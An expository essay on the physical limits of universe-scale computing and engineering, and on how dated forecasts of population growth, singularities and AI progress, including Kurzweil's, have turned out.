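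*A Computational Anthropic Principle* (Sivanandam, 2010) gives a quick estimate of the most information a universe-scale computer could hold, based on the density of dark energy, Λ, which is about 10⁻¹²⁰ in the natural units of quantum gravity. The distance to the horizon is about 1/√Λ, so the horizon's area is about 1/Λ. The area of a region's boundary limits the information inside, so the maximum is about 10¹²⁰ bits. Erasing a bit uses up some of this capacity permanently, so the total number of irreversible operations is also limited to about 10¹²⁰, however long the universe lasts.

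In 2004, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman made a more careful calculation, dividing the total energy a civilization could ever collect in an accelerating universe by the least energy needed to process a bit at the final temperature. They also got about 10¹²⁰ bits, and concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years.

That date is rough. Doubling every 18 months for 600 years gives 400 doublings, or growth by a factor of 10¹²⁰, which would be right for a civilization that started with a single bit. Starting from Lloyd's estimate of the computing people had done by 2002, doubling at the same rate would reach the same total in about 440 years. Kurzweil expects growth to stop earlier, in the twenty-second century.

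Heat is a more serious problem for his universe-scale computer. If each of its 10⁹⁰ operations per second erased a bit at today's background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the computer would need about 3 × 10⁶⁷ watts. Converting all the ordinary matter in the reachable universe into energy would keep it running for less than half a minute. Its operations would therefore have to be almost perfectly reversible.

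Krauss and Starkman had also argued that Dyson's plan would fail even without dark energy, because a system with a limited number of quantum states can't keep reducing the size of its energy steps forever. Dyson accepted this for digital life but thought that analogue life, which stores information in continuously varying quantities, might avoid this limit.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

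Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued in 2017 that a civilization might be able to compute more by saving its energy until the universe is colder, when erasing a bit takes less energy. Cooling from 2.7 kelvin to the temperature of the horizon lets the same energy erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. They suggested that advanced civilizations might be inactive for this reason, which would help explain why nobody has seen any.

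Cooling by a factor of 10³⁰ would take about 1.2 trillion years. The background temperature halves each time space doubles in size, so this much cooling requires about 100 doublings, and Ord expects space eventually to double every 12 billion years. By then, every galaxy outside the Local Group will have been out of reach for a trillion years, so the civilization would have to collect its resources before going dormant.

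In 2019 the reversible-computing pioneer Charles Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied that waiting gains nothing. Today's universe contains many systems far from their maximum disorder, and a computer can move its unwanted bits into those. The argument for waiting assumes that the disorder from erased bits can go only into the background radiation.

Blank memory is the simplest example. A computer can clear an unwanted bit by swapping it with a blank one, which produces no heat but uses up the blank. Erasing a bit uses up the universe's supply of order in the same way, by one bit at any temperature. A civilization can therefore erase the same number of bits whether it uses that supply now or later.

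The reply seems right about the physics, since it replaces an assumption about where waste must go with a full accounting of disorder. It also suggests that matter that has not yet collapsed leaves a lot of room for waste, because a black hole with the mass of the Sun can hold about 10⁷⁷ bits, vastly more than the Sun itself. Using that room might be very difficult in practice. The factor of 10³⁰ is not a reason for a civilization to wait, though it could still have others, such as developing better technology first.

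### If dark energy is weakening

The event horizon, the limit of 10¹²⁰ bits and the lowest possible temperature all depend on dark energy staying constant. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, a 2002 paper on the long-term prospects of intelligence, illustrates this with a story about astronomers in an imaginary universe. They first believe that it contains only matter, which would give them infinitely many galaxies and no event horizon. They then discover dark energy, and their descendants' prospects become far worse.

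Real astronomers may be revising their view in the other direction, towards a dark energy that weakens over time. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey run from a telescope in Arizona, maps millions of galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. In March 2025 its researchers combined their map with observations of exploding stars and the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The data fitted a weakening dark energy better than a constant one, at a significance of 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which set of exploding stars they used. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. Later that year, recalibrating the set of stars that had given the highest figure reduced it from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma.

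Researchers describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1, and dark energy can drive acceleration only while w is below −⅓. The recalibrated data give w of about −0.8 today, rising by about 0.07 each time cosmic distances grow by a tenth of their present size. If that continued, dark energy would stop driving acceleration once distances had grown by about two thirds. But this trend comes from a simple formula fitted to the past, and nobody knows whether it holds for the future.

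If dark energy faded away completely, the event horizon and the minimum temperature would both disappear. *The expanding universe* (2017) explains that a flat universe containing only matter has no event horizon, so light from any distance eventually arrives. Without a minimum temperature, Krauss and Starkman's limit would no longer apply, which would reopen the argument over Dyson's plan. If dark energy instead settled at a lower constant value, the horizon would still exist but would be further away. If it became negative, the universe could eventually collapse, as the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory requires.

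Even with any of these changes, the universe would take a long time to cross. In a universe containing only matter, the distance light can cover, measured by how far apart galaxies are today, grows roughly with the cube root of time, so going twice as far eventually takes eight times as long. If the universe expanded that way from now on, a signal would need about 160 billion years to reach the most distant matter we can now see.

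## What overcoming gravity would require

Kurzweil's claim that a future civilization will "overcome gravity" can mean three things. The civilization could spend energy to lift matter, as every rocket does. It could steer large bodies such as asteroids, planets and stars, often with the help of gravity. Or it could change the laws of physics or the fate of the universe. Known physics allows the first two, so their feasibility depends on how much energy and time they take. Changing the laws is a much stronger claim with much less evidence.

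### Taking planets apart

Launching one kilogram from the Earth's surface fast enough that it never falls back takes about 63 million joules, roughly the energy in a kilogram and a half of petrol. To take the whole planet apart, a civilization would have to lift it away layer by layer. Suppose the planet has the same density throughout, and a core of mass m and radius r remains. Lifting a thin layer of mass dm off that core takes Gm dm/r joules, where G is the gravitational constant. For a planet of mass M and radius R, all the layers together take

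3GM²/5R joules.

| Body | Energy to take it apart | Time the Sun takes to give off that much |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 2 × 10³⁰ joules | 78 minutes |
| The Earth | 2 × 10³² joules | About a week |
| Jupiter | 2 × 10³⁶ joules | About 170 years |
| The Sun | 2 × 10⁴¹ joules | 19 million years |

The true figures are somewhat higher, because planets and stars are denser toward the center. At its present rate of energy use, the world would take more than 300 billion years to consume the energy listed for the Earth.

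Much of the heavy matter that Kurzweil's projection needs lies inside the giant planets. If a civilization surrounded the Sun with collectors in 2100 and used all their power to take Jupiter apart, it would finish around 2270, more than a century after Kurzweil's date for reaching the limits of the solar system. Fusion could remove this delay, since Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and fusing about two millionths of that hydrogen would release enough energy for the job. Nobody knows how to build the machinery for this, but Jupiter's gravity does not make it impossible.

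### Deflecting asteroids

People have already moved one small body on purpose. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. According to *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, the crash slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. Rock thrown off the surface added to the push, so the total momentum transferred to Dimorphos was between 2.2 and 4.9 times the spacecraft's own, depending on the asteroid's mass.

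NASA reports that the crash of its DART spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit around its larger companion, Didymos, by 33 minutes. The crash also changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by 0.15 seconds, the first time a human-made object measurably altered a natural body's path around the Sun. The pair's speed changed by only 11.7 micrometres per second.

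The pair travels about 3.5 kilometres in 0.15 seconds, so the shift would take nearly 4,000 years to add up to the Earth's radius. If Dimorphos had been travelling alone, the same crash would have shifted it that far in less than twenty years.

The results were hard to predict in detail. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft found one face of Dimorphos flattened into a crater as wide as the asteroid. The crash also left Dimorphos tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of boulders now orbit the pair. The orbit changed much more than predicted.

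DART's nudge to the asteroid Dimorphos supports Kurzweil's example of a probe that protects the Earth, although he imagined blasting an asteroid out of the sky. But the Earth is about 10¹⁵ times as heavy as Dimorphos, so steering planets would take a different method.

### Moving the Earth

The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and *Astronomical engineering* examines how people could move the Earth outward to keep it habitable. In 6.3 billion years the Sun will be about 2.2 times as bright as it is now, and the Earth would have to be one and a half times as far away to receive the same sunlight as today. Moving it there would take 8.7 × 10³² joules, about four times the energy needed to take the Earth apart.

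In this plan, the energy comes from Jupiter. A large icy or rocky body passes close to the Earth and pulls it forward, which raises the Earth's orbit slightly. The body then passes Jupiter and regains the energy it lost. About a million passages would be enough, one every 6,000 years. Gravity would transfer nearly all the energy, since the engineers could steer many distant comets into suitable orbits with only small course changes.

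This is a good example of what Kurzweil means by controlling gravity without repealing it. It is very slow, though, and one badly aimed passage could cause a collision that destroys the life it was meant to save.

### Moving a star

Leonid Shkadov described the best-known design for moving a star, the Shkadov thruster, in 1987. Forgan (2013), in *On the Possibility of Detecting Class A Stellar Engines*, explains how it works. A giant curved mirror hovers on one side of the star, where the push of starlight balances the pull of gravity. The mirror reflects light back towards the star, so more light escapes on the other side. The escaping light carries momentum away, which pushes the star and mirror in the opposite direction, while gravity holds the two together.

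If the star gives off power L and the mirror reaches an angle ψ from its own centre line, the thrust is

F = (L/2c)(1 − cos ψ).

A mirror covering half the sky around the Sun has ψ = 90°, which gives a thrust of 6.4 × 10¹⁷ newtons. The Sun is so heavy that its speed would change by only 10 metres per second in a million years and 10 kilometres per second in a billion.

*Constraints on the abundance of 0.01c stellar engines in the Milky Way* (2020) puts the top speed at about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the speed of light, or 100 kilometres per second, for any star. The star's fuel sets this limit. A star turns roughly 0.07 per cent of its mass into light during its main lifetime, and this mirror can accelerate it to half that fraction of the speed of light.

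The mirror would need little material. Sunlight could hold it up only if it weighed at most about 1.5 grams per square metre, compared with about 80 for office paper. Even at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the half-sphere would have less than a quarter of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid.

Keeping it in place is harder. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, modelled a simpler, flat mirror and found that a uniform disc is always unstable. If it drifts inward, gravity exceeds the light pressure and pulls it into the star; if it drifts outward, the light pushes it away. A heavy ring supporting a lightweight reflector could in principle stay in place without active control. McInnes calls such projects "clearly speculative".

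A Shkadov thruster would not gather enough matter for Epoch Six. Space expands by about 70 kilometres per second for every 3.3 million light years. A star moving towards us at 100 kilometres per second would therefore still recede if it started more than about 5 million light years away, unless the gravity of nearby galaxies helped.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists newer designs, some of which are meant to produce much greater acceleration. A star moving at a hundredth of the speed of light could make headway against the expansion of space from up to about 140 million light years away. That is less than 1 per cent of the distance that light leaving today can cover.

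### When a computer becomes a black hole

Gravity also limits how tightly a computer's matter can be packed. A mass M collapses into a black hole, a region from which not even light escapes, once it fits inside a radius of

2GM/c².

The Earth would become a black hole only if it were squeezed to its Schwarzschild radius of 9 millimetres, so ordinary computers are far from collapsing. But the Schwarzschild radius grows in proportion to the mass, while the radius of a solid ball grows only with the cube root of the mass, so a large enough ball would always collapse.

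To avoid collapsing, a cold universe-scale computer containing 10⁴⁸ kilograms of matter would have to be more than 300,000 light years across, about three times the width of the Galaxy. Signals would take at least 300,000 years to cross it, and packing the parts closer together to shorten the delay would make the computer collapse.

The computer would also have to consist of at least 10¹⁷ separate bodies, because no known pressure can support a cold body heavier than about two or three Suns.

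Lloyd considered deliberately collapsing his one-kilogram ultimate laptop into a black hole. Its radius would be 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton. Its maximum computing speed would stay the same, but its memory would fall from 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶. A signal could travel around the hole in about the time one bit takes to change, so all the parts could work on a single chain of steps.

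Black holes lose mass by giving off Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole used as a computer would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations. It would release as much energy as 20 million tonnes of TNT. A black hole with the mass of the Sun would last for about 10⁶⁷ years, but its full output would take that long to arrive.

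It is unclear whether anyone could read the answer from a black hole computer. Stephen Hawking first concluded that the radiation from a black hole is random, which would mean the result is lost. Lloyd relied on work in string theory suggesting that the information comes out scrambled. If so, a programmer would encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole and look for the answer in correlations across the radiation. Hawking accepted in 2004 that the information survives, and calculations since 2019 have strengthened that view.

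Information that survives in a black hole's radiation can still be useless in practice. In 2013 the physicists Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden argued that decoding the radiation would probably take even a quantum computer a time that grows exponentially with the hole's information content. For 10¹⁶ bits, that time would be hopelessly long, and the decoder would have to be far more powerful than the black hole. There is also no tested theory of quantum gravity, so nobody knows which computation the hole would perform. Kurzweil's view that a well-organised black hole would be the most powerful computer for its size assumes that both problems are solvable.

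### Wormholes

Kurzweil's main candidate for a way around the speed of light is a wormhole, a tunnel through space that could join two distant places. He relies on a 1988 proposal by physicists Michael Morris, Kip Thorne and Ulvi Yurtsever, which is consistent with general relativity if a suitable material exists.

That material must have negative energy. Light rays that converge as they enter the tunnel have to spread apart as they leave, but the gravity of ordinary matter only pulls rays together. Without something that pushes them apart, the tunnel closes before anything gets through.

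A typical wormhole design with a throat of radius r needs negative energy equivalent to a mass of about c²r/G. For a throat one metre in radius, that is roughly two thirds of the mass of Jupiter. Kurzweil points out that tiny machines would need a throat only micrometres wide, but a radius of one micrometre still requires negative energy equivalent to about the mass of Ceres. Some designs need less.

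Quantum theory allows small amounts of negative energy. In the Casimir effect, the space between two metal plates has less energy than ordinary empty space. With a gap of one micrometre, the difference is only about 0.0004 joules per cubic metre. In the 1990s Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman showed that, at least for simple quantum fields, larger amounts of negative energy can last only for shorter times.

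Theorists have since described wormholes that quantum effects can hold open. Ping Gao, Daniel Jafferis and Aron Wall proposed one in 2016, and Juan Maldacena and two colleagues proposed another in 2018 that uses known kinds of forces and particles. But going through these wormholes takes longer than travelling between their ends through ordinary space, so they would not help anyone fill the universe sooner.

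The 1988 proposal has a similar problem. The builders would make both ends of the wormhole in one place and then carry one end to its destination on a ship. In Kurzweil's example, the ship takes 25 years to reach the star Vega at almost the speed of light, but only three months pass on board. People on Earth could step through after three months, but they would arrive at Vega 25 years in the future. The first visitors would therefore reach Vega no sooner than light could have. Measured by clocks in the galaxies being filled, filling the universe would still take billions of years.

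A wormhole that already joined two distant places would avoid this delay. Kurzweil mentions a proposal that many wormholes formed just after the Big Bang and still exist, but astronomers have found none.

### A changing speed of light

Kurzweil's other idea is to change the speed of light. He cites measurements of the fine-structure constant, α (about 1/137), which sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Its formula contains the speed of light, so a change in α could mean either that light once travelled at a different speed or that another constant in the formula had changed.

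In 2001 the astronomer John Webb and colleagues reported that billions of years ago α was about seven parts in a million smaller than it is today. They had studied light from quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, after it passed through clouds of gas. Later observations with a second telescope pointed to a larger α in another part of the sky. In 2015 Jonathan Whitmore and Michael Murphy, who had worked on the original result, found that small distortions in the telescopes' wavelength scales could account for much of the signal.

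Better measurements have found no change. In 2022, Murphy and colleagues used a more accurate instrument on one bright quasar and measured a difference of 1.3 parts in a million, with an uncertainty just as large. Atomic clocks also limit any present drift to around one part in 10¹⁸ a year. If the 2001 shift had happened evenly over ten billion years, the drift would have been hundreds of times faster than that limit.

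Even if Webb's result had held up, speeding up light by seven parts in a million would shorten a 100,000-year trip across the Galaxy by only about eight months. Kurzweil answers that engineers amplify subtle effects, but a natural drift would not show that anyone could control it. Since α also determines how atoms hold together, a large change would disrupt the chemistry of any machine it reached.

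### New universes and the fate of this one

Kurzweil also suggests that a civilization might create new universes. In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found that, under ordinary general relativity, the builders would have to start from a singularity, a state of infinite density. They and Jemal Guven later proposed that quantum effects might remove this requirement, but a firm answer requires a theory of quantum gravity.

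If it worked, the new universe would expand into its own space, and from outside it would look like a black hole. Kurzweil acknowledges that no such theory allows communication between universes, beyond passing on basic laws and constants. Creating one would therefore not reorganise our own universe.

Creating a bubble of lower-energy space might change how physics works locally. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. If such a bubble formed, it would spread at almost the speed of light, and particles inside it would have different properties. It would also destroy everything it reached, including its makers. Nobody knows how to create one or choose the physics inside it.

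Kurzweil has written that the fate of the universe is a decision intelligence has yet to make. The overall expansion depends on the average density of matter and energy, and moving galaxies does not change that average. To stop the acceleration, a civilization would have to alter dark energy throughout space, and no known process can do that.

### Whether a greater intelligence would find a way

Kurzweil's general answer to obstacles like these is that a vast intelligence could master any mechanism it discovered for getting around them. He said of shortcuts past the speed of light that "if there are ways, they'll be found". That is plausible, but in his 2005 book he went further and bet that people will get around the speed of light within a couple of hundred years. Greater intelligence makes people more likely to find a way if one exists, but it is not evidence that one does.

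The physicist David Deutsch defends a more careful version of this optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His principle is that anything the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. Deutsch argues that if some change to the world could never happen, no matter what anyone knew, this would be a regularity in nature that people could test and explain, so it would itself be a law of physics.

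Deutsch's principle is a good reply to anyone who thinks moving a star is too big a job for intelligent beings. It doesn't help with wormholes, because nobody knows whether the laws of physics permit useful ones. It also sets no limit on the resources or time a task might take. Decoding a black hole's radiation might be possible under this principle and still take far longer than the universe has existed.

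No amount of intelligence can produce a technology that the laws of physics forbid. Inventors spent centuries trying to build perpetual motion machines, and better physics eventually showed why they could not succeed. A superhuman mind might quickly prove that faster-than-light travel is also impossible.

Today's laws are incomplete, though, and it is unclear how far they bind future engineers. Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, starts from a problem raised by the philosopher Carl Hempel. "Physics" could mean what physicists know now, which probably excludes things they will later explain, or everything they will ever know, in which case nobody can say today what it excludes. Beenakker answers that some known limits on information already constrain future physics, so engineers could not make a computer faster once it reached them.

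That answer works better for some limits than for others. One of Beenakker's three examples is the Margolus–Levitin limit on computing speed, and Jordan later showed that applying it to every computation requires an extra assumption. The speed of light is a much firmer limit because it is part of the structure of relativity, which has passed many precise tests.

New physics has both removed limits and added them. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could shine for only tens of millions of years. He did not know about nuclear fusion, which lets it shine for about ten billion. But Newton's mechanics set no maximum speed, and Einstein's relativity introduced one. A theory of quantum gravity could likewise show that a usable shortcut through space is possible or that none can exist. The theory would still have to agree with relativity wherever experiments have confirmed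 relativity, so any shortcut would probably depend on conditions far more extreme than any yet tested.

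## How dated predictions have turned out

The dates given in some predictions of runaway growth and superhuman machines have now passed, and astronomers have since tested a premise of one prediction about the far future. Most of the early predictions overestimated how much would happen by their dates. In the past few years, many forecasters have instead expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

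### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

The most precise date came from a 1960 article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. According to Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026), they collected 24 estimates of world population at dates from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them.

Crowding slows the growth of most species. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at removing obstacles to its own growth. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population, as models of an intelligence explosion let it rise with software quality. With N as the population and t as the year, their best fit was

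N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a hyperbola, on which population doubles whenever the time left halves. A doubling took about 100 years in 1827, with 200 years left, and about 25 years in 1977, with 50 years left.

The fitted date was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) points out that the decimal .87 falls in mid-November and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, the forecast also depended on a cooperative world society, an unlimited food supply and no large-scale disaster such as nuclear war.

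The article's population forecast did well for three decades, although critics dismissed it immediately. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote two years later that the prediction would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable. The curve gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, and the world had passed 5 billion by 1987. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports on an essay by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the forecast consistently beat conventional projections, which were too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

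After that the curve failed completely. It gives 26.6 billion people for 2020, while the United Nations puts the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the failure to about 1993, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

Anyone watching the growth rate could have seen the break coming much earlier. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts world population at 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974 and 5 billion in 1987. Population therefore grew by about 2.1 per cent a year between 1960 and 1974, faster than the 1.7 per cent on the curve, but by only 1.7 per cent a year between 1974 and 1987, when the curve required 2.1. The slowdown was hard to see in the population totals because the earlier growth had put them ahead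 of the curve.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after von Foerster's article came out. He said von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Others put the peak as late as 1970.

The feedback described by the equation had stopped working. For most of history, better technology let more people survive, and the larger population then improved technology further. In the twentieth century, families with higher incomes and more schooling, who increasingly lived in cities, chose to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, about the cut von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended.

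A warning can turn out wrong because it persuaded people to act. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) describes a conference in Vienna, held on the predicted day, where researchers debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it. But income, schooling and urban life explain most of the fall in births, so counting von Foerster's forecast as a warning that worked would be too generous.

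### Later curves of the same shape

Yakovenko refitted the curve to data up to 2023. On a hyperbola, 1 divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. From about 1700 to 2000 the data follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but then they bend away from it. Before 1700 they follow a different, slower curve, so von Foerster's single equation for two thousand years combined at least two periods with different growth patterns.

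Yakovenko predicts that the world's population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 rather than become infinite. That peak already looks too low. The United Nations' estimate for 2026 is slightly higher, though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run a little lower. The United Nations also expects growth to continue to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Johansen and Sornette fitted similar curves to population, world output and stock market indices, and got a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. But such data determine the date only loosely. Assumed dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all gave reasonable fits to the population data. When they estimated the date by fitting a simple curve, they got 2078. They got 2052 only after adding oscillations that speed up as the date approaches.

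They knew population growth had already slowed, so they interpreted the date as the start of a new kind of growth rather than the point where growth becomes infinite. This makes the forecast more sensible but much harder to score, because many changes around the middle of the century would fit it.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) is the most careful fit of this kind. He fitted a model to the value of everything the world produced each year from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. In half of his simulations starting from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047, and the 95 per cent range extends 16 years either side. When he started the same model in 10,000 BCE, the median date was 1527.

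Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, and he tested where his model fails. Nineteenth-century growth was faster than the model predicts from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower. A simpler curve he fitted to the same data predicts that world output will rise from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, which can be checked fairly soon. That rise requires growth of about 11 per cent a year. From 2000 to 2019, output grew by less than 4 per cent a year.

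One of Roodman's colleagues replied, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, that the most plausible models explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. In those models, good ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs a growing population. Growth accelerates only when higher output leads to more people, which it no longer does. If AI systems can do people's work, higher output could again produce more workers. Roodman's date therefore depends on whether machines restart this feedback, which data from 10,000 BCE onwards cannot show.

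A month before von Foerster's date, Li and colleagues wrote that hyperbolic growth was back "as a hypothesis about software". They also found a limit on how well anyone could predict such an event. In their model, improvements arrive at random but increasingly often. Even for a forecaster who knew the model's settings exactly, the uncertainty would stay a fixed percentage of the time left. The date might be uncertain by several years with ten years left, and by several months with ten months left.

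### Good's and Vinge's dates

In 1965, I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist within the twentieth century, but none did. This one miss is weak evidence against him, since events called only "more probable than not" should fail to happen fairly often. However, Good gave no argument for choosing 2000 rather than 2050 as the date.

Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. His prediction that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 is harder to judge. No machine of 2023 was more intelligent than people in general, but the much stronger systems of 2026 also use the methods behind that year's language models.

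Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 Vinge considered the Singularity more certain than any account of how it would happen, and thought the process was not important. The failure of any one technology therefore can't refute his forecast. But if the date turns out to be right, that will be weak evidence that his reasons were sound.

### Tipler's Omega Point

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that life will fill the universe and steer its collapse towards a final state, the Omega Point, in which computing power becomes infinite. Unlike most forecasts that intelligence will engineer the universe, his relied on a premise that astronomers could test, namely that the universe will collapse.

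Freeman Dyson had hoped that life could think forever by cooling down, whereas Tipler relied on heat. If the universe collapses faster in some directions than in others, its temperature also varies by direction, and a civilization could draw energy from the difference. That energy supply grows without limit as the universe shrinks.

A computer could perform infinitely many operations in a finite time if its speed rose in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the time left. It would perform the same number of operations each time τ halved, and τ can halve without end. The final moments would seem to last forever to the minds running on such a computer. Tipler expected these minds to recreate everyone who had ever lived.

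Tipler's forecast requires the universe to stop expanding and collapse. The discovery in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating was evidence against this. Tipler also predicted that the Higgs boson, then undiscovered, would have a mass of about 220 gigaelectronvolts, give or take 20. Physicists found it in 2012, with a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts.

Tipler kept the theory but changed the role of life in it. In later papers, he argued that the universe cannot expand forever, because black holes would eventually evaporate and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. Something must therefore stop the acceleration, and he proposed that future civilizations will do so as they convert ordinary matter into energy. In his account, using up the matter would also cancel the energy of empty space that drives the expansion, and gravity would then pull everything back together.

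This reply is ingenious but weak. Nobody has observed the conversion process it needs or the effect that process is supposed to have on empty space. If information survives when a black hole evaporates, as now seems likely, Tipler also loses his reason for thinking that the universe must collapse. The reply also removes the theory's main advantage, which was that astronomers could test it by measuring whether the universe would collapse by itself. They cannot measure what civilizations will do to the universe billions of years from now.

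### How often Kurzweil has been right

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than Good, Vinge or Tipler, and assessments of his predictions range from 7 to 86 per cent correct. The 86 per cent figure is his own, from 2010, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates have been much lower.

Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions about 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct (they came true a year or two late), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent.

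Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the plan for sending probes to other galaxies, divided the predictions for the same year into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. Nine people made 531 ratings on a five-point scale from true to false. The ratings split roughly evenly between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was a good result for predictions made ten years ahead.

In 2020 he repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book. 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, and more than half of their ratings were "false", the lowest on the scale.

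The software engineer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest score, about 7 per cent accuracy, after judging the predictions himself in a 2022 review of well-known futurists.

Much of the disagreement is about how loosely to interpret the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as correct, partly because people carried computers in their pockets. A stricter judge would say that a phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing. Allowing for lateness matters much less, since the score Kurzweil gave himself would still be 78 per cent without it.

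The target year affects accuracy too, because many products that Kurzweil expected by 2009 already existed in 1999 as prototypes or expensive early versions. His predictions for 2019 relied more on trends continuing for another decade. Any percentage of correct predictions also depends on how the judge divides up the text, because one mistaken idea about virtual reality can count as one wrong prediction or as ten.

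None of these scores adjusts for difficulty. A forecaster can score 90 per cent by predicting things nearly everyone expects, while one who scores 30 per cent on events that others thought impossible may be more useful. Kurzweil gave no probabilities for most of his predictions, so nobody can check whether he was more confident about the ones that came true.

Some of his predictions contain numbers, which leave less room for interpretation. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019, which was then his estimate of the human brain's capacity. Nvidia's H100 chip, released three years after that date, performs about a tenth as many and cost roughly $30,000, so its performance per dollar was about 300 times lower than he predicted. If performance per dollar doubled every sixteen months, closing that gap would take eleven years.

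The shortfall delayed AI less than Kurzweil's reasoning implies, because companies spent billions of dollars on data centres full of expensive computers instead of waiting for a cheap one as powerful as a brain. His date for human-level AI could therefore turn out to be about right even though his forecast of computing prices was wrong.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI for 2029, but he has described the milestone in different ways. His bet with Mitch Kapor is about the Turing test. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a far stronger prediction of his, that AI will match every human ability by then.

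AI systems have already passed short versions of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act as a particular kind of person, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time.

The bet sets a much harder test. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. Two hours gives an expert judge many more chances to find a weakness. A very capable system could fail by knowing too much or answering too quickly, so the test measures imitation as well as intelligence.

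Progress on the stronger claim has been fast but uneven. Li and colleagues describe how an OpenAI system proved in September 2026 that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time under a smooth outside force, which very few mathematicians could have done. The same month, OpenAI reported that its coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a member of its research staff, but that human steering was still important. Because the agents still needed people to direct their research, they could not yet do everything people can.

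The subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) repeats a common joke about such forecasts, comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is forever twenty years in the future. This is a fair criticism of forecasters who keep moving their dates, but Kurzweil has kept the date he published in 1999, which was thirty years away then and is three years away now. His prediction is still open, but it is much more plausible than it seemed when he made it.

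### Forecasters who were too slow

The clearest evidence that people underestimated AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting contests and studies the results. In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, it collected probabilities from "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, and from experts on AI and other risks.

One question was whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Three other questions were about how well AI would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7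 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

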